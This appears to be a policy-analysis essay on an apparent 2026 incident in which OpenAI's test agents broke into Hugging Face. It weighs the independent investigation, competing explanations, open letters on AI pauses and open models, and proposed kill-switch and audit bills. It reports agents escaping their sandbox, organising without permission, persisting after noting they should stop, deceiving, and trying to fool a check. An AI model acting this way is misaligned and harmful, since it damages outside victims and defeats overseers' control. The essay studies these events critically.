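- They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period.
- They had seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. The adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
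- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan had been for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice.
- They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They needed it because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

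Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn used the comparison to argue for a regulator with the power to demand evidence. A reader went further in a comment on the forum LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, saying that nobody could call it independent in any sense, since OpenAI could cut what it disliked and refuse to invite the researchers again.

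The commenter is right about the incentives but goes too far. The investigators publicly contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, and they say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some of the other criticism is also overstated. Kahn asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The report says the researchers had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and attributes the gap partly to resets of the machines the agents were using. Newton pointed out in a later Platformer column that no law required OpenAI to disclose this much.

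The restricted scope did more harm than the power to redact. Outsiders examined what the agents did, but nobody independent of OpenAI checked and reported publicly on what its staff knew in May and June or why they let the tests continue. OpenAI's admissions on those points are credible because they embarrass the company, but they may be incomplete.

The investigators may be biased too. Both of their organisations study the danger of losing control of AI, so they may find the agents' teamwork more striking than others would. They warn that their AI assistant could have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and could also have made the agents' deceptions look more innocent.

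### How the readings fared

The evidence strongly contradicted the theory that OpenAI had staged the attack as a stunt. Four days before confessing, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe, an unlikely question from a company that had staged the attack, unless the question was also an act. Hugging Face's separate records also pointed to OpenAI, and the confession led to an account of ignored warnings and a pause in some of OpenAI's training.

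The capability explanation gained support, though the agents' persistence and numbers mattered at least as much as brilliance. They found previously unknown flaws and divided the work among hundreds of participants. They also failed at most of what they tried, got in one another's way and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

The findings also supported some of the safety camp's claims. Agents organised themselves without permission, and many carried on after writing that they should not. But Yudkowsky's forecast was that a system that broke out would go on to improve itself in secret, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test. Some even gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which is hard to describe as self-preservation. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The findings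 also don't settle whether to support Miotti's ban, which depends on what future systems will do and on the ban's downsides.

The August reports supported the control-failure reading most, although its early versions slightly misplaced the failure. Klonick wrote that someone had "left the door open", and Williams suspected a badly built test environment. The agents got through partly by finding unknown flaws, which even a careful company might have missed. The larger failures were that OpenAI did not run its monitoring on these tests and resumed them after several warnings. Hutchins had pointed to poor monitoring in July. The wording of OpenAI's post gives some support to his charge of promotion, but the August reports do not reveal the intent behind it.

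The August reports do not address the complaint about restricted American models, so it stands roughly where it did in July. Commercial safeguards did obstruct a victim's investigation, but Hugging Face still finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days, and using a model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials private. Platformer added that a downloadable model with strong hacking abilities might help attackers more than defenders. One incident can't settle which side such models help more.

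People could also agree on the facts and still disagree about how to divide the blame between the model and OpenAI. OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A less persistent model might also have given up on the impossible tasks. If changing either the setup or the model's persistence would probably have prevented the attack, calling one of them the real cause is a judgement about what people should expect of AI companies. People who think a company must be able to contain whatever it builds will blame OpenAI, while those who doubt that any company can do so for long will see the model as the larger problem. The two causes also overlap, because OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate.

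After the reports came out, both sides had the same 91 pages to read, but the argument resumed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as several AI "civilizations". Critics scolded him for drawing attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn accepted their point but defended the metaphor as a way to help non-specialists understand what had happened.

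## Open letters and the dispute over why people sign them

An open letter leaves less to guess about than a break-in, because anyone can read the full text the day it appears. People still argue over who really signed it, what the signers meant and who benefits from it. Most signers didn't help write the letter, and a signature doesn't show which parts persuaded them. Readers guess why people signed, often based on what they already think of the organisers or the best-known signers.

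### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

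Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but some of the other famous names on the list were fake. An early version included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, whose own company the letter asked to pause. FLI removed both and told a reporter it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name soon reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's was added near the top, according to Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Impostors also signed as Yann LeCun of Meta and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* noticed that the Xi entry misspelt China's name.

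FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until it could check them. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), it blamed malicious entries and an early leak of the letter. Some people in the industry told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the names on the list, which went too far because a Reuters reporter had confirmed that Musk signed, and Bengio defended the letter at a press conference.

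Several of the real signers disagreed with parts of the letter. Gary Marcus thought it imperfect but right in spirit. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, doubted that a six-month pause, the letter's main request, was the best idea. FLI replied that it had never expected full agreement. Its staff had written the text after consulting Bengio and a few other experts, and everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

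Within the safety camp, Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The present-harms camp was more hostile. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply. FLI had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Bender objected that the risks in the paper were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information people rely on and to the natural environment, and had never been about AI that was too powerful.

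Much of the response to the letter addressed what it said. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four researchers, who agreed with some recommendations, such as watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* attributes AI's harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

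In their reply, the researchers also call FLI, the letter's organiser, a "longtermist organization", meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and associate it with a vision of "posthumans" who colonise space (quoted in Axbom 2023, *I also urge you to read this just-published message*). Reuters reports in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Mitchell said the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI".

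The criticism of the letter's text is partly fair. FLI asked whether "nonhuman minds" might replace us, and it cited a paper about existing models to support a warning about much stronger ones. But it also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and several of its requests would apply to existing systems. The letter does not mention space colonies, and someone could sign it without having heard of longtermism.

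### Whether Musk wanted time to catch up

Other critics asked which companies would gain from a pause. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit set at GPT-4 was aimed mainly at OpenAI and gave other companies, including many where signers worked, time to improve their own products. The best-known version of this charge is about Musk. His foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He also incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March 2023, less than two weeks before the date on the letter, and the public learned of it in April.

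So Musk stood to gain, and he had not told readers of the letter about the new company. This makes the charge reasonable but doesn't prove it. He had given FLI $10 million in 2015, years before GPT-4 existed, so his concern about AI predated any interest in catching up with it. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk said in June 2023 he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause. If that is true, he can't have been relying on the pause to catch up. But he said it after the pause had failed, when he had nothing to lose by saying it.

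Musk was also one of tens of thousands of signers, and the charge doesn't apply to most of them because they had no AI company to promote.

### What signers said about their reasons

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the other signers directly for *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed, and the students spoke personally with 21.

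Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read it all. They signed for other reasons:

- Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious.
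- Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to draw regulators' attention to AI's risks.
- The software researcher James Koppel, who did worry most about human survival, said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risks more seriously.

Many of the interviewees worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power, much as the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers did. Anyone who took their signatures as support for longtermism was therefore mistaken. A critic could still reply that signing adds credibility to the whole text, whatever the signer privately thinks. FLI benefited from Vardi's name, and readers of the list could not have known about his objections.

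The sample limits what we can conclude from these answers. Even if none of the 37 contributors had expected a pause, as many as 106 others, or 74% of the whole group, might have. The group was also a tiny fraction of all signatories. Struckman and Kupiec put the number of signatures above 50,000, while FLI's page now shows 31,810, perhaps because FLI counts only signatures it has checked.

The contributors read and approved what the paper said about them. This protected them from misquotation, but it also limited the paper to reasons they were willing to make public. Someone who signed to hold back a competitor would be unlikely to tell a student so. Their disagreements with the letter are more believable, because it is slightly embarrassing to admit to signing something you think is mostly wrong. Their claim that they never expected a pause is somewhat weaker evidence, because no pause had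 happened by the time of the interviews in April and May, and admitting they had expected one could have made them look naive.

Researchers have also studied the public discussion on X, but it can't reveal motives.

 

Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, collected tweets about ChatGPT and large language models from the two weeks on either side of 28 March 2023, when the letter became widely known. They searched the tweets for "risk", "danger" and "harm", three prominent words from the letter. Use of these words jumped on 28 March and returned to its usual pattern the next day. Much of the jump came from a few influential, widely retweeted accounts.

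The average tone of the tweets barely changed. On the researchers' preferred measure, which runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the daily average stayed between about 0.02 and 0.18. They conclude that the letter had very little influence on sentiment, but the average would also have stayed the same if groups had moved in opposite directions, as they did in the nanotechnology experiment. The search terms favoured people who already used technical language, and would have missed tweets about the letter that didn't mention ChatGPT or OpenAI.

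### The extinction statement

The next letter, published on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence in which more than 350 researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the signers. Vardi had signed the pause letter while disagreeing with most of it, but this letter was too short for anyone to do the same. It also asked for no particular action, so readers were free to guess which policy the signers wanted.

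One common guess was that the heads of AI companies wanted regulation that would favour them. Large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones. Three kinds of evidence would support this claim:

- internal messages that discuss the statement as a way to get such rules
- lobbying for rules that would burden competitors more than the company itself
- private opposition to rules that would restrict the company, from executives who ask for regulation in public

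No internal messages of that kind seem to have become public. There is some evidence of the other two. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the developers of the most powerful models, which would probably have been harder on newcomers than on OpenAI. In June 2023 Time reported, based on documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act.

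This is fair evidence that OpenAI wanted regulation on its own terms. It is much weaker evidence about why Altman signed, because an executive who sincerely feared extinction might also think a particular European rule was badly designed. The claim also doesn't explain the academics' signatures. Hinton, for example, had just left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

### The July 2026 letter for open models

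Two more letters appeared within a week of OpenAI's admission, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The first, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared it on 24 July in his first post on X. The letter's first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the search company Perplexity. OpenAI and Google signed later.

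Hugging Face had used an open model to analyse the intrusion, which gave the signers a useful argument, but their more immediate reason for writing was a possible ban on Chinese open models. Forlini (2026) explains in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was considering the ban after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released an open model that rivalled the best American systems. The government was also investigating complaints about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The signers asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with theft, and argued that open models help defend against cyberattacks.

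Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to it on 27 July. He opposed a ban, but disputed the claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. The letter did acknowledge that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, which was part of his case.

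Most of the other reactions Platformer collected barely addressed the text. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta simply agreed with Huang. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, called Anthropic a hypocrite for training on other people's work without paying and then complaining when competitors trained on its outputs. The accusation may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether open models help attackers.

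Forlini focused on the signers' interests. Open models bring Nvidia more customers for its chips, and companies such as Replit, which builds products on other people's models, get a cheaper and more flexible supply of them. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome". Forlini conceded that some of the signers' concern was probably genuine. Her point about interests applies to Anthropic too, since it sells access to closed models and loses business when others copy them.

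The most damaging evidence about any signer was a report, repeated by Platformer, that OpenAI had lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models. If the report is accurate, OpenAI privately asked for something close to the opposite of what it publicly signed. That would be much stronger evidence about its motives than that it might profit from the letter.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

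Employees of AI companies signed the second letter, which appeared on 28 July. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

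The letter doesn't mention the Hugging Face intrusion, though Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the two. At least one signer, Meta data engineer Walker Smith, also connected them, calling the intrusion an undeniable warning. Anthropic, which endorsed the letter along with OpenAI, pointed instead to its June research on AI that helps build its successors. The intrusion may have brought in more signatures, but the list doesn't show how many people would have signed without it.

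akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 had left comments. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The named signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By 2 August, Willison (2026) was reporting 1,324.

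The comments reveal as much disagreement as the interviews of 2023 did:

- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.
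- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, and listed harms to workers, democracy and the environment.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement conflicted, because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

Only about 6% of the signers commented, and those with unusual views may have been more eager to explain themselves. Still, The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found that the signers disagreed with one another.

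The letter's wording let people with different views sign it. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, praised it for not requiring signers to decide whether it was time to slow down or how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the letter existed, but he went through it clause by clause and objected to the same vagueness. He suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing models that break out of tests, while many signers meant preventing machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought the ambiguity was deliberate.

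Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, also in the safety camp, had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause. He thought the letter read almost like a call for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said the world might have to pace AI development. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the letter and promised unhappy accelerationist followers to fight a permanent pause.

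Mowshowitz describes harsher critics, who saw the letter as the start of an international tyranny or dismissed the signers as greedy or deluded, but he doesn't quote them. If his summary is fair, the charge of tyranny at least concerned the letter's request, though the letter left open what the tools would be, while the charge of greed concerned only the signers. Some opponents also overlooked the letter's condition and treated it as a demand to slow down immediately. Sympathetic readers could easily overlook the condition too. In September the legislators behind three state AI laws wrote, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

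### What a signature can show about motive

The researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of "Pacing the Frontier" signers at each company with its staff count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about AI, but they also had less to fear from signing, because their chief executive had signed too. The 267 anonymous signers presumably saw some risk in giving their names. The other 96% of staff at these companies can't all be counted as opponents, since some may have been cautious, busy or unaware of the letter.

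People can also fit a list of signers to almost any theory about the signers' interests. In 2023 critics said that companies trailing OpenAI wanted a pause so they could catch up. In 2026 the employees who signed came mostly from leading companies, and a critic could say they wanted to preserve their companies' lead. If signatures from trailing and leading companies both count as proof of self-interest, the theory doesn't predict who will sign. To test it, critics would have to say in advance which companies would gain from a letter, then check whether those companies' employees signed more often than people with nothing to gain.

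Even that test would miss people whose beliefs and interests favor the same position. Amodei may sincerely think that powerful open models are dangerous, and his company would also profit if customers had fewer of them. Huang may sincerely think they make the world safer, and his company sells the chips they run on. Either man might have taken the same position because of the belief alone or the profit alone, so it's impossible to tell from the position which mattered more. People also tend to choose employers whose aims they share and to be convinced by arguments their work depends on.

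Interviews can show that signers disagree with a letter, or with one another, but they are a poor way to find motives that people want to hide or haven't noticed in themselves. Better evidence comes from occasions when signers stand to lose something by acting on their stated beliefs. The OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023 risked more than those who signed a letter their employer had endorsed, although Microsoft's job offers reduced the risk. For companies, the most useful comparison is between the letters they sign and the laws they lobby for.

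## Whether first framings last into law and policy

Each reading of the Hugging Face intrusion implies a remedy. If the machine was too powerful to control, the government needs the power to shut such machines down. If the company was careless, the law should require audits and incident reports, and make companies pay for the damage they cause. If the victim lacked good tools, legislators should protect the open models that helped it. Bills and agreements have dates, which makes it possible to check three things:

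- whether anyone had proposed the remedy before the public heard of the incident
- whether its sponsors put it forward before the main facts came out
- whether they changed the text afterwards

A first framing has clearly lasted into policy if legislators adopt a new remedy because of it and keep that remedy after the facts support a different explanation. If somebody already wanted the remedy before the incident, the framing may not be why legislators adopted it. People can also keep using a framing's words and believing its claims after the facts contradict them, whether or not this affects the law.

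### Focusing events and ready-made solutions

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect legislation. He defined a focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Such an event affects a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. His cases included hurricanes, earthquakes and oil spills. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended about fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over who should pay for spills. Birkland found that focusing events led to more serious policy debate where experts and advocates had already organised around the problem.

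The intrusion fits this definition fairly well, except perhaps in who knew about it when. Birkland thought it mattered that everyone learned of a disaster at the same time, because powerful groups then had little time to prepare their version. Congress and the public learned of OpenAI's role together, on 21 July 2026, but from an account that OpenAI had written.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why proposals are often ready when a disaster happens. Kingdon described problems, proposals and political conditions as three mostly independent streams. Advocates may spend years refining a proposal while they wait for a problem to attach it to. When a suitable problem and favourable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. On this account, a bill that appears two days after an incident is probably an older idea whose sponsors saw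 an opportunity.

### The proposals of July 2026

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues.

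Other politicians thought the incident supported what they already wanted. Senator Mark Warner had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. He said the intrusion was "precisely why" the country needed secure testing with government involvement (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who had called for legislation to slow AI down, asked for mandatory testing and international cooperation (Washington Examiner, *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, 2026). The day before he introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte said the hack showed the need to fund the federal body that assesses advanced models (Whitford, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, 2026).

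More recently, in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked Congress to investigate the incident itself.

| Reading | Remedy it implies | Proposal | Older than the first public report? | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway machine | Power to shut models down | AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, in a draft of 13 July | In committee in late November |
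| A careless company | Audits and incident reports | FRONTIER Act | Yes, as part of a longer draft of 4 June | A sponsor's new summary on 19 November, without new bill text |
| A careless company | Incident reports | Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, from June | Still a separate bill in August |
| A careless company | A congressional inquiry | Public Citizen's letter | No, 31 July | Outside researchers investigated in August, on OpenAI's terms |
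| A model that needed outside testing | Government tests before release | Warner's NSA proposal | Older than OpenAI's admission, at least | Warner repeated the case for it after the admission |
| Defenders without tools | Protection for open models | The industry letter for open models | No, 24 July, though officials were already considering a ban on Chinese models | Absent from both July bills |

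The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to "these two recent incidents", one of which was the Hugging Face intrusion. Surprisingly, the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July 2026, 1:07 p.m. on every page. The agents were still attacking Hugging Face that day, and Hugging Face did not report the intrusion publicly until 16 July.

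The other incident fits the date better. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and Lieu's office complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". That complaint is as much about unclear legal powers as about a runaway machine. The press release also simplifies what happened by attributing the controls to the models' hacking abilities. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives Anthropic's fuller explanation, that the government had learned of a way around one model's safeguards.

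The intrusion may still have affected how much attention the bill got and when the sponsors introduced it, though late July is a busy time for new bills anyway because the House leaves for its August recess. The intrusion certainly affected how they described the bill. Lieu warned that powerful systems can "go rogue", and his office said that GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The office did not mention the lowered guardrails or the unreleased prototype that turned out to be behind most of the attack, though OpenAI had disclosed both two days earlier.

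Some of this wording has lasted. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page that helps voters lobby Congress, says that two models "escaped their testing sandbox" and that an Anthropic model broke into nearly all of an agency's classified systems. It says the latter was an authorised test but leaves out the doubt about whether the model broke in or only found weaknesses. In late November, three months after investigators had counted about 700 participants in the intrusion, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still attributed it to "an autonomous agent". It headed that passage "The breach behind the bill", which the stamp on the draft contradicts.

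### What the bills would have done

The Kill Switch Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to keep the ability to stop the system and would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

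The qualifying incidents include a model that hides its actions from a monitoring system, escapes control, or causes at least ten deaths through unintended behaviour, but they must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) pointed out within days that this might exclude the intrusion, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. A lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". The prototype would probably fall outside the bill anyway, since the bill covers systems that companies offer to outsiders.

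An earlier report might have helped. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. If a 15-day rule had applied to internal tests, the company would have had to report this by about 10 June, a month before the attack. It would have had to report the alert of 27 June by 12 July, a day after agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Moran's other bill sets a seven-day deadline, according to an opinion piece on Lieu's website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026)). Under that bill, the report on the June alert would have been due by 4 July. Either deadline would have helped only if staff had recognised the signs as reportable, and in June they advised letting the test continue.

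The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what the August reports revealed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main requirements increase with a company's size:

- All of these developers would report critical safety incidents to a new official at the Commerce Department.
- Large developers would also publish a safety framework, which must cover internal use of their models, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it.
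- The largest would need continuous assessment by an outside organisation that holds a government licence and can see unredacted records.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests. It does not define the phrase, so a company could dispute whether a particular incident qualifies.

The sponsors can't take much credit for foresight. Their text is stamped 22 July, when they knew little about OpenAI's earlier warnings. The same six members had released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June (ArcaMax). They already believed that AI companies needed outside checks, and the facts that emerged in August happened to support them. One of the six, Erin Houchin, described the intrusion much as Lieu did, as a system that "broke out" of its testing environment.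 She used that description to argue for disclosure, saying such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The sponsors had also removed whistleblower protections, which the August reports made more relevant. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the June draft protected whistleblowers throughout the industry, while the FRONTIER Act omits those protections. Investigators have found no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to alert the authorities, but some employees saw early signs of trouble. The change Trahan proposed in November concerned the power of states to keep stricter AI laws, not whistleblowers. As introduced, the bill would override state rules on the same subjects, and Lieu opposes treating federal standards as a maximum. This dispute over state laws began before the intrusion.

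Both bills combine the two main readings. The Kill Switch Act would require incident reports and make companies preserve records after a shutdown order, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's power is stronger in one respect, because it covers development and internal use. It would also be the only power federal officials could use to restrict a model over such a risk, which could conflict with Homeland Security's powers if Congress passed both bills.

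Both would fine companies, but neither sets up a way for a victim such as Hugging Face to claim compensation. That remedy follows naturally from the careless-company reading.

Some of the other remedies also fit the incident poorly. Warner and J.B. Branch of Public Citizen both wanted testing before release. Branch, who called the intrusion a "foreseeable governance failure" (Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*), also asked for cybersecurity standards. The intrusion happened during a test of models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so a requirement to test more would help only if it also made the tests safer.

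Commentators who thought defenders lacked tools proposed two different remedies. The engineer Junade Ali told the Washington Examiner that security teams needed access to defensive AI, which companies could provide without opening their models to everyone. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, opposed a simple ban on Chinese models, arguing that a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from defending its own networks. This overstates the role of the Chinese model, which only analysed logs, though a ban would still have made that analysis harder.

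Protecting open models could also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider how companies release their models when it updates which ones the law covers, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

### The White House accord

The only agreement that took effect was voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They now have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, but face no penalty if they don't (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives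 Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Audits therefore reached policy, while the new shutdown power did not. This doesn't show that officials had accepted the careless-company reading, because a company can volunteer to hire an auditor far more easily than to let the government close it down. The administration had also preferred voluntary arrangements before the intrusion. In early June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. At the launch of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

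The July intrusion may have made the companies more willing to sign the accord, but so may the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September. The accord's term "Super Intelligence" suggests a machine of enormous power, but its contents are internal controls, audits and board oversight, which one would ask of a bank.

Public Citizen's letter argued in July that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. The accord is still voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

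### Klonick's argument about lasting rules

Klonick worried that a mistaken first framing could produce a bad law that legislators would then struggle to replace. Her argument has several steps:

1. OpenAI described the intrusion as the work of an extraordinarily capable machine.
2. Legislators who accept that description look for ways to stop powerful machines, such as a kill switch.
3. A kill switch doesn't address disabled safeguards, poor containment or the lack of outside supervision.
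4. Once a rule exists, changing it is costly, even if most people agree that it works badly.

Her example of the last step is the cookie notice on websites. Many people consider these notices ineffective, but companies have built systems to comply with the rules, and it is hard to get people enthusiastic about starting again. She preferred incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to others and security standards for internal tests.

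The exception for testing supports her third step, since the Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the intrusion. The dates are a problem for her second step, because OpenAI's account of 21 July can't have led anyone to write a bill that already existed on 13 July. The remedy also predates the bill. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Oldenburg and Papyshev also found repeated references to an "off switch" in MIRI's 2025 manifesto.

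The safety camp's influence is visible among the bill's supporters. Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed it as a step towards addressing the risk of human extinction. But other supporters made different arguments. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted companies with shutdown controls would release products sooner. Moran said AI should keep advancing. So someone can support a kill switch without accepting the safety camp's view of the machine.

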